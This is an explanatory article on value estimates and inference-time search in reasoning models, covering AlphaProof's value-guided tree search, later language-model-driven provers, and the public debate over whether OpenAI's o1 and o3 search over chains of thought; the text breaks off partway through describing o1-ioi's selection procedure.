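# Learned value estimates and inference-time search in reasoning models

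## Chains of thought, values and search: the basic concepts

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its reasoning, often at great length, before it gives an answer. OpenAI's o1 made the approach widely known in 2024. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program scores the answers, and the training procedure makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to high scores. Outsiders have guessed that this also teaches the model to estimate how likely its partial reasoning is to lead to a correct answer, and that the model or the product around it uses these estimates to search among possible approaches, much as chess and Go programs do. Separating the ideas in these guesses requires some terms from reinforcement learning.

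### Traces and outcome rewards

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software draws one and appends it to the text, then the process repeats. The rule that assigns these probabilities is the policy, written π. The prefix is the problem together with whatever the model has written so far, and it serves as the "state" in reinforcement learning terms. A trace is one complete chain of thought with its answer. Traces can be long. *Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) allowed 50,000 tokens for each attempt at an olympiad proof. It is often easier to treat a whole line of reasoning as a single action, and *Scaling of Search and Learning* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) notes that the theory works equally well for tokens, steps or entire solutions.

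In the plainest training set-up the reward arrives only at the end. A verifier, meaning a program or model that judges a finished answer, gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is an outcome reward. The update that follows has a simple shape, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes as

update ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(a | s)

The first factor, Ψ, is a number that measures how well things went. The second is the direction to move the model's parameters to make action a more likely after prefix s. If Ψ is positive, the action becomes more likely, and if it is negative, less likely.

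If the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two succeed, the average reward is 0.25. Subtracting this average from each attempt's reward gives every token in the two successful traces a Ψ of +0.75 and every token in the six failed traces a Ψ of −0.25. DeepSeek-R1's training used a group baseline of this kind. Habits such as checking work or abandoning a bad idea become more common if they tend to precede right answers, even though nobody tells the model to use them.

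All tokens in a trace share one grade. As Wen and colleagues point out, a small mistake at the end of a proof can lower the grade of all the good reasoning before it. Assigning credit more finely requires some measure of how promising the trace was before and after each step.

### Value and advantage

That measure is the value. For a prefix s,

V(s) = E[final reward | prefix s]

where the average runs over all the ways the policy might continue. When rewards are 0 or 1, V(s) is the probability that the trace will end in a correct answer. The advantage of a step a is the change it makes:

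A(s,a) = V(s·a) − V(s)

Here s·a is the prefix with the step added.

Suppose a weak model is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, but 6 numbers (the multiples of 15) are in both lists, so the answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. The model reaches 47 in only 20% of its traces, so the value of the bare problem is 0.20. More than half the time, it counts the overlap twice and answers 53. If 60% of continuations succeed when a trace opens with "six of these numbers are divisible by both", that opening has an advantage of 0.60 − 0.20 = +0.40.

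Averaged over the policy's own choices, the advantage is always zero, because V(s) is itself the average of V(s·a) over the steps the policy might take. Some lines gain and others lose. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, use Bayes' rule to show which do which:

log-odds of V(s·a) = log-odds of V(s) + log [ P(a | s, success) / P(a | s, failure) ]

A step raises the value exactly when it is more common in traces that will succeed than in traces that will fail. In the example, the remark about the overlap raises the odds of success from 1:4 to 3:2, a factor of six, so it must be six times as common in traces that will succeed as in those that will fail.

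In real traces, a single step can sharply change the estimated chance of success. In one problem that Wang and colleagues examined, the model correctly wrote that sin²x = 0 but then claimed that the only solution was x = 0, and the estimate fell by 0.992. In another, the correct step of choosing 2 of the remaining 4 items raised it by 0.430. Such steps seem to be the exception, though. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) measured steps on a set of competition problems and found that most barely changed the chance of success.

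A value is always defined for a particular policy. The fuller notation is V^π(s), and dropping the π can lead to mistakes. Given the same half-page of working, a strong model may finish correctly nine times in ten and a weak one only one time in ten, so the value depends on the model as well as the text. Each training update changes the policy and therefore the true value of every prefix. Lambert uses this to distinguish a value function, whose training targets come from the current policy and change with it, from an outcome reward model, which predicts correctness from a fixed set of labelled answers.

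### Value and step correctness

The value of a chain of thought measures how likely it is to succeed, not whether its latest line is correct. The weak model may open with "there are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5", which is true. But this model usually goes on to add the two numbers, so the value might fall from 0.20 to 0.10 after that line. Another model might write, incorrectly, that there are 34 multiples of 3. If it nearly always recounts and fixes the error, the value might still be 0.9.

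The distinction matters because people call both kinds of scorer process reward models, meaning models that score individual reasoning steps. Human annotators usually label whether each step is correct, which Lambert notes is not necessarily the same as whether it is on the right path. Human labels are expensive, so many teams generate labels by having a model complete the solution several times from each step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes the two usual methods. A soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, which is an estimate of value. A hard label is 1 if any continuation reaches it. With eight continuations, an incorrect step from which the model recovers only one time in twenty will still get a hard label of "correct" about a third of the time.

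Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, labelled the steps of the same 860,000 solutions in two ways, once by continuations and once by asking a language model to judge each step. They then tested how well the resulting process reward models could find the first error in a solution. Continuation labels gave a score of 40.1 out of 100 and the judge's labels gave 46.5. A smaller set of human labels gave 56.5, although that set also differed in other ways. When the task was to pick the best of eight finished answers, the order was reversed, with 65.9% for continuation labels, 65.3% for the judge's labels and 64.9% for the human labels. These gaps are small, but the pattern is what one would expect if the continuation-trained models had learned something closer to value than to correctness.

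### What it costs to measure value

Nobody can compute the average in the definition exactly, because it covers every possible continuation, but one can estimate it by sampling. A rollout is a continuation from a prefix to the end, so that its result can be scored. Kazemnejad and colleagues describe a procedure that feeds the prefix back to the model, samples K rollouts and averages their rewards. This is easier with text than in most environments, because restarting from the middle requires only the prefix.

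Suppose 16 rollouts produce 12 successes. The estimated value is 12/16 = 0.75, with a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 16), or about 0.11, so the true value could plausibly be 0.6 or 0.9. Halving the standard error takes four times as many rollouts. Advantage estimates are noisier because each is the difference between two noisy numbers. Detecting a change of 0.05 near this value, with a standard error of 0.025, would take about 600 rollouts from before the step and 600 from after it.

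The compute required grows quickly. Sixteen rollouts at each of 100 prefixes in a single trace, with continuations of 10,000 tokens, come to 16 million tokens. Wang and colleagues generated about 5.9 million continuations just to check their work, sampling 128 from each of nine points in roughly 5,100 responses.

This is why people train a model to predict value instead. A value model, or critic, takes a prefix and outputs a number. Usually, every prefix in a trace gets the trace's final 0 or 1 as its training target. Each target is crude, but the prediction that minimises squared error over many traces is the average outcome, which is the value. Once the critic is trained, an estimate takes one pass through a network instead of 160,000 sampled tokens. However, a critic can be confidently wrong, and running it again does not correct the error, whereas more rollouts always bring an estimate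 closer to the true value.

### Selecting and searching

Several procedures use extra computation at inference time. Majority vote and best-of-n choose among finished traces, which *VersaPRM* (2025) calls reranking. Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search guide the reasoning while it is still in progress, so they need a way to score a partial trace.

**Majority vote** samples several traces and returns the most frequent answer. Eight traces from the weak model might end in 53, 53, 47, 53, 48, 53, 47 and 59, in which case the vote returns 53, which is wrong. More samples do not help. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that the accuracy of voting converges to a limit fixed by the model's distribution of answers. Voting works when the right answer is the most common one, so a success rate of 20% can be enough if the errors are scattered over dozens of different numbers. Here the errors concentrate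 on 53 because the traces share a mistake.

**Best-of-n** samples n traces independently and keeps the one that a scorer ranks highest. With a perfect checker, it fails only if every trace fails. If the weak model solves a problem 20% of the time, eight samples all fail with probability 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so best-of-8 succeeds about 83% of the time. This calculation does not apply to a 20% average across a whole test, because success rates can differ between problems. If the model always solves a fifth of the problems and never solves the rest, even a thousand samples per problem leave the score at 20%.

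A common variant, weighted best-of-n, adds up the scores of all traces that share an answer and returns the answer with the highest total. If the four traces ending in 53 score 0.5 each and the two ending in 47 score 0.9 each, plain best-of-n returns 47, but the weighted variant returns 53, because its total is 2.0 and the total for 47 is 1.8.

Perfect checkers exist for formal proofs and, nearly, for code with good tests. In other domains, the hard part is picking the right answer from the samples. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled a small Llama model up to 10,000 times per problem on competition mathematics. The share of problems with at least one right answer among the samples rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. When majority vote or a reward model had to pick the answer, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.50%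 to 41.41%, so these methods often failed to pick a right answer that was among the samples.

**Beam search** spends computation on promising prefixes. In the version of Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, one samples N first steps, scores them, keeps the best N/M, samples M next steps from each survivor, and repeats until the solutions are complete. Let N be 4 and M be 2, and suppose the weak model proposes these openings, with their true values:

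- "There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5": 0.10
- "There are 34 multiples of 3": 0.05
- "Six of these numbers are divisible by both": 0.60
- "List the numbers one by one": 0.05

Finishing each opening once gives a 68% chance that at least one trace is right. Beam search drops the second and fourth openings and finishes each of the others twice, which also produces four traces but raises the chance to 87%. The gain depends on the scorer. A scorer that judged only correctness would give the first and third openings the same score, since both are true. Errors in a scorer also compound, because search favors whatever the scorer overrates. Beam search also takes longer. *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* (2025) observes that independent samples can run in parallel, while beam search has to proceed step by step.

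**Monte Carlo tree search** never discards an opening for good. It keeps a tree of prefixes and, for each one, a count of visits N and of successes w. Rush and Ritter, in *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, give the cycle for language models:

1. Select: walk down the tree from the problem to a prefix with no continuations yet.
2. Expand: sample a few possible next steps and pick one.
3. Roll out: continue to the end and check the answer.
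4. Back up: add the visit, and the success if there was one, to every prefix on the path.

At each fork, the selection step takes the branch with the highest w/N + α√(ln N_parent / N). The first term is larger for branches that have succeeded more often, and the second is larger for branches with few visits. In an example with α = 1, after ten rounds the "divisible by both" opening has 3 successes in 5 visits, the "33 and 20" opening has 0 in 4, and the listing approach has 0 in 1. Their scores are 1.28, 0.76 and 1.52, so the search tries listing again. If listing fails again, its score drops to about 1.10 and the search returns to the "divisible by both" opening.

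Full rollouts make every search cycle computationally intensive. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, replaced them with a trained value model, and *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) applies the same substitution to chains of thought.

### Three claims to keep apart

Someone who says that a reasoning model "knows" when it is on the right track may be making any of three claims.

The weakest claim is that value can be estimated. This is hardly in dispute for any model that can be sampled and any problem with a checkable answer, because one can run enough rollouts and count the successes. A good critic makes the same estimate with less computation, and a probe, a small predictor that takes the model's internal activations as input, might do so too. In all these cases, the estimate may be useful only to the person measuring it.

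A stronger claim is that the model uses such an estimate internally: some quantity in its activations tracks the chance of success and affects whether it continues, backtracks or stops. A phrase like "wait, that can't be right" in the chain of thought suggests this, but outcome rewards would reinforce the phrase wherever it tended to precede right answers, whether or not an estimate produced it. Changing the quantity inside the model and checking whether the chain of thought changes to match would provide better evidence.

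The third claim is that a deployed product searches with a value estimate, meaning that software around the model scores unfinished prefixes and decides which ones to extend. Only the system's code or its developer's word can settle this. Training methods can't, because a developer can use a critic throughout training and delete it before release. The appearance of a trace can't settle it either. Rush and Ritter describe work that trains a model to write out an entire tree search, including dead ends, as one continuous text, with no search program running. A product that samples a hundred traces and takes a majority vote also doesn't use a value estimate.

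## AlphaProof: tree search guided by a trained value network

AlphaProof is a theorem prover that Google DeepMind modeled on AlphaZero, its board-game program. A trained network estimates how far each unfinished proof is from completion, and a search program uses those estimates to choose where to work next. AlphaProof writes computer-checkable proofs rather than prose, so it isn't a reasoning model in the usual sense. But among systems with a published design, it comes closest to what people imagined was inside o1.

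### AlphaZero's training loop

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes a single network that takes a board position and outputs a probability p(a) for each move a and a number v that predicts the game's result z (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win). Before each move, the program runs Monte Carlo tree search from the current position, using v in place of rollouts. The search favours moves with a high p(a), a high value or few visits.

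The search usually improves on the network's first guess. Suppose the network gives a capture 60% and a quiet move 10%. If the positions that follow the capture keep getting poor values, the search shifts its visits to the quiet move, which might end up with 70% of them. Training then pulls the network towards this result by minimising

(z − v)² − Σ n(a) log p(a)

where n(a) is the share of visits that went to move a. (The full formula also penalises large parameters.) The first term trains the value on how games end, and the second trains the move probabilities to match the search. A better network makes the next search better, and the loop repeats. AlphaZero started from random play and overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours. Once fully trained, it lost none of their 100 games, although it examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million.

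### Proving theorems as a one-player game

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The user states a theorem in Lean's formal language and proves it with tactics, short commands that each change what remains to be proved. At every point, Lean displays the current hypotheses and remaining goals. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) treat this display as the state and a tactic as an action.

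For example, four tactics can prove that "P and Q" implies "Q and P". The first assumes "P and Q" as a hypothesis. The second splits the goal into two subgoals, Q and P. The third proves Q from the second half of the hypothesis, and the fourth proves P from the first half.

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. Its encoder reads the state, its decoder writes six candidate tactics at a time, and a value output attached to the encoder estimates how much work is left. Lean runs each candidate. The search program discards tactics that fail and merges those that lead to the same state, so it doesn't explore that state twice.

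### What the value predicts

AlphaProof gives each tactic a reward of −1, so the value of a state is minus the number of tactics still needed, not a chance of success. Where a proof splits into branches, only the longest branch counts. In the example, the starting state has a value of −3, although the proof contains four tactics, because the last two are on separate branches.

Hubert and colleagues count only the longest branch to encourage the system to split problems into parts of similar difficulty, though they acknowledge that adding up the branches would have been more natural. A split into branches of 12 and 3 tactics has a value of −12, while a split into branches of 8 and 7 has a value of −8, though both need 15 tactics in total.

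The value output learns only from completed proofs and disproofs, because the training program discards failed attempts. The usual critic for chains of thought trains on failures as well. AlphaProof's training data contains no hopeless states labelled as hopeless, so the network's output for such a state is an extrapolation, roughly the length a proof would have if one existed. The value also measures only a proof's length, not how hard the proof is to find. A state one tactic from the end has a true value of −1, even if the network would almost never generate that tactic.

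### Searching a tree of subgoals

The search first converts the value V into a score between 0 and 1:

Q = 0.99^(−V − 1)

A state one tactic from completion scores 1, a state ten tactics away scores 0.91, and a state a hundred tactics away scores 0.37. At an ordinary state, where one successful tactic is enough, the search follows the tactic with the highest

Q(s,a) + c(s) · π(a|s)^(1/τ) · √N / (N(s,a) + 1)

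Here π(a|s) is the network's probability for the tactic, N(s,a) is the number of visits to it, N is the total number of visits to all tactics at that state, and c(s) is a weight that grows slowly with visits. The second term again gives a bonus to tactics with few visits.

Hubert and colleagues report in their paper's supplement that they set τ to 200, so the network's probabilities have almost no effect in this formula. A tactic with probability 0.5 gets only about 3% more weight than one with probability 0.001. The search therefore chooses among tactics already in the tree mainly by value. The policy matters mainly because it determines which tactics enter the tree. With the published settings, a state gets a second batch of six tactics only after about 2,150 visits.

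After a split, every subgoal needs a proof, so the search uses 1 − Q in place of Q, which directs it to the unproven subgoal that looks hardest. For subgoals that need 12 and 3 tactics, 1 − Q is 0.10 and 0.02. Starting with the harder one makes sense because any work on the easier one is wasted if the harder one can't be proved. Researchers call this an AND–OR tree because some nodes need only one branch to succeed and others need all of them.

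AlphaProof keeps one search tree for the whole proof attempt and can return to any earlier state until it finds a proof or runs out of budget. AlphaZero can't go back in this way because it plays against an opponent and has to commit to each move.

### Training on 80 million statements

The network was first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on 300,000 pairs of proof states and tactics from Mathlib, Lean's library of human-written proofs. The Mathlib proofs also provided the first examples for training the value output to estimate how many steps remain in a proof.

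AlphaProof needed many different theorems to practise on, and people had written relatively few in Lean. The team therefore fine-tuned a Gemini language model to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements, with many versions of each problem. Mistranslated statements were still usable for training, because AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove any well-formed statement. For each statement, the training program chose between the two tasks at random, with equal probability.

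The main loop resembles AlphaZero's. The current network guides a search, Lean checks the result, and the network trains on what the search found. However, the policy learns from the tactics in finished proofs, while AlphaZero's learns from visit counts. This phase used about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips), and the translation used another 100,000. By the end, the network could solve about 30% of a set of past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems with 300 search steps. Early versions couldn't reach that level even with far more search.

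### Test-time reinforcement learning

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof resumes training during inference, using variants of the problem. Gemini writes some of these variants, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible lemmas. A separate program creates others by making small systematic changes to the hypotheses and goals. The process generates further variants from the promising ones for up to 15 rounds, yielding hundreds of thousands of distinct statements.

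A copy of the trained network then repeats the same loop of search, checking and learning on the target and its variants instead of the general collection. It stops working on a target once it has a proof. This training changes both of the network's outputs, so the value estimates late in the run come from a network specialised in one problem or a small group of problems.

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on 258 past non-geometry IMO problems and 189 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. The table shows the share solved at each average budget per problem.

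| Budget per problem | IMO, all | IMO algebra | IMO number theory | IMO combinatorics | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% | 39.4% |
| Test-time training, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% | 45.5% |
| Test-time training, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% | 56.1% |

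Searching for 360 times as long raised the IMO score by 10.5 percentage points. Test-time training added another 14.6 points but used 1,000 times as much compute as the longer search. At 500 TPU-days each, the 258 problems come to 129,000 TPU-days, more than the whole main phase of reinforcement learning. Scores on combinatorics problems improved little at any compute budget. All these scores measure the whole system, so they don't separate the value network's contribution from the policy's.

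At the 2024 IMO, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof solved three of them, including one that only five contestants solved. Each of the three took two to three days of test-time training. Some problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers for each. On two of these problems, AlphaProof disproved at least 98% of the wrong candidates, with no more than ten minutes of search on each. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate geometry system, it scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. The next year, Harmonic's prover Aristotle, which also combines a fine-tuned model with Monte Carlo tree search, reached gold-medal level, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026).

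### Why this is harder in ordinary text

If the value network overrates a state, the search wastes time there, but it can't return a false proof because Lean checks proofs exactly. For reasoning in ordinary language, a program can often check the final answer but not the argument, and language models that grade written proofs make mistakes.

Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement it is given. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, report that their prover found a valid disproof of a formal statement meant to express the Poincaré conjecture, a famous theorem about three-dimensional shapes, because the statement had left out a hypothesis.

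A Lean state is also compact. It contains the hypotheses and goals that matter for the rest of the proof, regardless of how the prover got there, so the search can merge two routes to the same state and treat subgoals as independent problems. The corresponding state in a chain of thought is the entire text so far, which may run to tens of thousands of tokens, include abandoned ideas and rely on unstated assumptions. Two chains of thought that have reached the same point in the mathematics may have almost no sentences in common.

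Actions in Lean are also short, with tactics in the Mathlib training examples averaging about 17 tokens, and Lean can run each one immediately to check whether it works. In ordinary text, a single token usually contains too little information to be worth evaluating, while the number of possible paragraphs is enormous. Silver and colleagues had already suggested that simple moves and win-or-lose results may make Go easier for a network to learn. DeepSeek tried tree search with a value model on ordinary text while developing R1, without success.

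### AlphaProof Nexus: language models take over the search

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a newer DeepMind system that searches differently from AlphaProof. It is built around Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general language model. In the basic version, which has no value network, the model edits a Lean file, receives the compiler's error messages and tries again. Several copies can run in parallel without sharing anything.

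The full version keeps a database of proof sketches, which are Lean files with gaps. A smaller model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, ranks seven sketches at a time by how promising they look. The system turns these rankings into Elo ratings, the kind used for chess players, and picks which sketch to develop next with a formula much like AlphaProof's. The rating serves the same purpose as AlphaProof's value estimate, but it comes from a general model that follows written instructions and was not trained to predict which sketches lead to proofs.

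Nexus keeps AlphaProof as an optional tool for filling small gaps in a proof. AlphaProof's trained value network guides the search only within each gap, typically for 400 steps and without test-time training. Language models choose the overall strategy.

The full version solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the highest-rated sketches for a sample of the problems it failed to solve. Many moved the entire difficulty into one unproven lemma that restated the theorem. Others relied on "known results" that the model had made up. The compiler kept these overrated sketches from passing as proofs.

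The team then ran simpler versions on the nine solved problems, and the basic version solved all of them. The full version cost two to five times less than the basic one on two problems and about twice as much on most of the others. AlphaProof on its own, with about 64 TPU-hours of tree search per problem, solved none, although the team didn't try its test-time training. The most direct test of what AlphaProof adds compares the basic version with and without AlphaProof as a tool. On four of the six problems in the team's main comparison, the difference was within the margin of error, and on the other two AlphaProof made proofs cheaper to find.

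Moalla and colleagues pushed the simple approach further. Their system, h1, gives a language model efficient access to Lean and has it summarise its progress whenever an attempt fails, but imposes no search structure. With recent OpenAI models, h1 solved 670 of 672 Putnam problems and all six problems from the 2026 IMO. AlphaProof had solved 50 of 100 research conjectures that mathematicians had already settled. h1 matched that with DeepSeek V4 Flash, at an estimated cost of 30 cents or less per problem. Because the model changed along with the search method, this result can't isolate the effect of dropping the value network. On five of the Erdős problems, though, h1 used the same language model as the full version of Nexus and did at least as well on both solve rate and cost.

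## OpenAI's o1 and o3: what was guessed and what was disclosed

DeepMind published AlphaProof's search formula and training procedure. OpenAI released o1 without a comparable description, so outsiders had to infer its design from a blog post, a price list and staff remarks. Many concluded that o1, and later o3, searched over chains of thought using something like AlphaZero's method. OpenAI's later disclosures point to a simpler design, in which one model writes each chain of thought from start to finish. For some of its best-known results, OpenAI also sampled hundreds or thousands of finished answers and used a trained scorer to choose among them.

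### What OpenAI announced

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs*. The announcement attributed the model's abilities to large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, but it didn't name the algorithm or explain how training assigned credit to individual steps. Two graphs showed o1's accuracy on AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, rising with the compute used in training and with the compute used for each answer. OpenAI also published a few chains of thought in which o1 generated questions about its own reasoning and changed approach, but hid the rest from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

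On AIME, o1 averaged 74% with a single sample per problem, 83% with a majority vote over 64 samples, and 93% when a "learned scoring function" ranked 1,000 samples. OpenAI had therefore trained a scorer for o1's answers and used it for best-of-n selection. Such a scorer only has to score finished answers, so this is not evidence that o1 searched over partial chains of thought.

### Early guesses about o1

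ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles, published its guess the next day. In *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), it speculated that o1's reward signal came from an actor-critic system, which trains a policy (the actor) together with a value model (the critic). It also speculated that o1 searched or backtracked over its reasoning tokens at inference.

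Training a model with a critic doesn't imply that the model searches at inference time. OpenAI wrote that o1 learns to refine its chain of thought through reinforcement learning, which describes training. ARC Prize took this to mean that reinforcement learning refined the chain of thought at inference time.

ARC Prize recognized the pattern in o1's graph, where accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the compute per answer was multiplied by the same factor. Ryan Greenblatt had found this pattern on ARC-AGI by having GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, write up to 2,048 programs per puzzle and checking each one against the puzzle's examples. A graph of this shape therefore doesn't show whether a system used tree search or repeated sampling.

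In *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert proposed a more specific design, in which o1 writes several candidates for each reasoning step and rates them before continuing. The same network would write and rate the candidates, perhaps with an extra output for the ratings. The number of candidates per step would be fixed for users, but OpenAI could raise it for its own tests. This would be a tree search that looks only one step ahead.

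Lambert had three main reasons:

- o1-preview cost $60 per million output tokens, a high price for a model that he thought was no larger than GPT-4o. Generating and rating unseen candidates would explain where the money went.
- The graph of accuracy against compute per answer seemed to require a setting that OpenAI could turn up, such as the number of candidates.
- The published chains of thought contained phrases like "Wait, is that right", which he found odd for an ordinary language model, since such models tended to stick to their errors.

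An OpenAI representative had already told developers that o1 was a "model" and "not a system". Lambert thought this description might be incomplete, because a single model that rated its own steps would still fit it.

### Rush and Ritter's four hypotheses

Rush and Ritter organised the speculation into four "suspects", drawing on published research, conversations with experts and rumours from social media. They assumed that o1 was a single language model by the time it reached users, so their hypotheses mainly concern how OpenAI trained it.

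| Hypothesis | Training procedure | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | Sample many chains of thought and train on the successful ones | Simple, scalable, with good results in earlier work | Inefficient, and no evidence that it teaches correction or planning |
| Process rewards | Score steps during sampling to guide it, then train on successful chains | Scoring intermediate steps works | May not be enough for planning, and the scorer has to merge with the generator |
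| AlphaZero-style search | Run a guided search, check the results, then train both the guide and the generator | A major proven success in games | Complex, costly to keep many branches open, and at odds with OpenAI's comments |
| Learning to correct | Start from a failed chain, search for a successful correction and train on the whole text | Teaches correction and leaves one model at test time | Complex training and limited evidence |

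Value estimates matter most in the second and third hypotheses. Rush and Ritter's ideal process reward is the value of the partial chain, which a trained scorer would approximate. They note that a language model could serve as this scorer and write its evaluations into the chain of thought. A remark such as "Is that a good explanation? Hmm." might then be the scorer's output, although outcome rewards alone could also produce it.

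Even if the AlphaZero hypothesis is right, o1 may not search when a user asks it a question. OpenAI could have used search to produce good chains of thought and then trained the model to write similar ones without searching. The idea of explicit search still spread widely. Zeng and colleagues made search one of the four components of their roadmap for reproducing o1, and several replication projects used Monte Carlo tree search.

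### Why Lambert changed his mind

By December, Lambert had dropped his proposal. In *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024), he concluded that reinforcement learning could produce o1 without rewards for individual steps or any search at inference, and he gave new explanations for two of his three clues.

OpenAI no longer seemed to need an adjustable setting to produce its graph of accuracy against compute. Suppose a model attempts each of 100 problems 50 times, and its attempts vary in length. One can group the attempts by length and plot each group's accuracy. If longer attempts at the same problem succeed more often, the curve rises. Each group needs enough attempts at every problem, because otherwise one group might contain mostly easy problems and another mostly hard ones. OpenAI could have made its graph this way, but Lambert didn't know whether it had.

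The self-questioning phrases also had a simpler explanation. Lambert's team had trained a model called Tülu 3 with rewards only for final results, not for individual steps. When they let the training run much longer than was useful, the model began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that" several times in one chain of thought.

Lambert still expected OpenAI to use other models during training, for instance to find where a failed chain had gone wrong and supply a better next step, though this was also a guess. His argument removed the main reasons for thinking o1 used search at inference, but it did not prove that o1 didn't.

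Three of o1's developers gave a similar account in Sequoia Capital's interview with OpenAI's o1 research team. Noam Brown recalled long discussions about how to make a model backtrack and correct itself. The team then tried letting it think for longer as a baseline, and these abilities appeared almost by themselves. Hunter Lightman had doubted that he would ever see a language model backtrack, since it only predicts one token after another. He changed his mind after reading chains of thought in which the model noticed it was stuck and went back to look for another route. Brown also contrasted o1 with AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, whose Monte Carlo tree search suited Go but not poker. He said o1's way of thinking for longer was much more general. The developers saw the training themselves, so their account is stronger evidence than an outsider's reconstruction, though they were free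 to leave things out.

### o3 and the return of the AlphaZero guess

The debate revived on 20 December 2024, when OpenAI previewed o3. ARC Prize had tested it on 100 non-public puzzles and reported the results in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). o3 scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. GPT-4o had scored 5%. The larger run cost thousands of dollars per puzzle.

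François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmark, acknowledged that he was speculating when he suggested that o3 searches the space of possible chains of thought in a way "not too dissimilar to AlphaZero-style Monte-Carlo tree search". He presumed that some kind of evaluator model guided the search. Such a search would explain why a single puzzle could take tens of millions of tokens, since the system would have to explore and abandon many paths.

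Lambert replied the same day in *OpenAI's o3* (2024). He calculated that $5,000 per puzzle would buy about 80 million tokens at o1's prices, far too many for one chain of thought. Splitting them among 1,024 separate samples gave about 78,000 tokens each, which was quite plausible. He later noticed ARC Prize's token counts, which put the figure at about 55,000 per sample.

The smaller run supports him. It used 33.5 million tokens for 100 puzzles with 6 samples each, or about 56,000 tokens per sample. The larger run used 5.7 billion tokens, also about 56,000 per sample. It cost about 170 times as much per puzzle because OpenAI took about 170 times as many samples. The match is worse on a separate set of 400 public puzzles, where the smaller run used about 46,000 tokens per sample and the larger one used about 23,000. Still, all of these figures are small enough for a single chain of thought.

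Token counts don't show how OpenAI picked one answer from 1,024 samples. Lambert assumed a majority vote, partly because the research firm SemiAnalysis had reported that o1's "pro" mode used one. A trained scorer could also have chosen the answer without changing the number of tokens o3 generated. If so, Chollet would have been right that an evaluator was involved, but wrong to guess that it guided a tree search.

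OpenAI's Nat McAleese gave the company's position in a thread that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *o3, Oh My*. He described o1 as "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and said that o3 came from scaling up that training. In *How far can reasoning models scale*, Epoch AI interpreted one of OpenAI's graphs as showing that o3's reasoning training used ten times as much compute as o1's. More training could therefore explain at least part of o3's improvement over o1 without any new search method.

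Denny Zhou, of Google DeepMind's reasoning team, went further and called the combination of search and current reinforcement learning methods a "dead end", according to *OpenAI's o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI*, on Kowatek's blog. He admired that language models reason by generating thoughts token by token, without relying on a search over possible texts. Zhou worked for a competitor, so his remark is evidence of what an expert thought promising rather than of how o3 works.

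The preview's performance was also a poor predictor of the released model's. OpenAI had trained the preview model on 75% of ARC-AGI's public training puzzles, and it later confirmed that the o3 released in April 2025 was a different version. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported that the released model scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. Chollet later used a broader term, "test-time adaptation", for systems that adjust to a new task while working on it. According to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*, the term covers synthesizing new chains of thought, which a model could do with or without a separate search program.

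### o1-ioi: choosing 50 programs from thousands

In February 2025, OpenAI described its programming systems much more fully in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*. One of them, o1-ioi, had competed in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. OpenAI built it by training o1 further with reinforcement learning on programming problems and adding a hand-designed procedure for choosing which programs to submit.

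The contest had six problems, each divided into subtasks worth some of the points. Contestants could submit up to 50 programs per problem and kept their best score on each subtask. OpenAI's procedure worked as follows:

1. Rewrite the problem separately for each subtask and sample 10,000 programs for each one.
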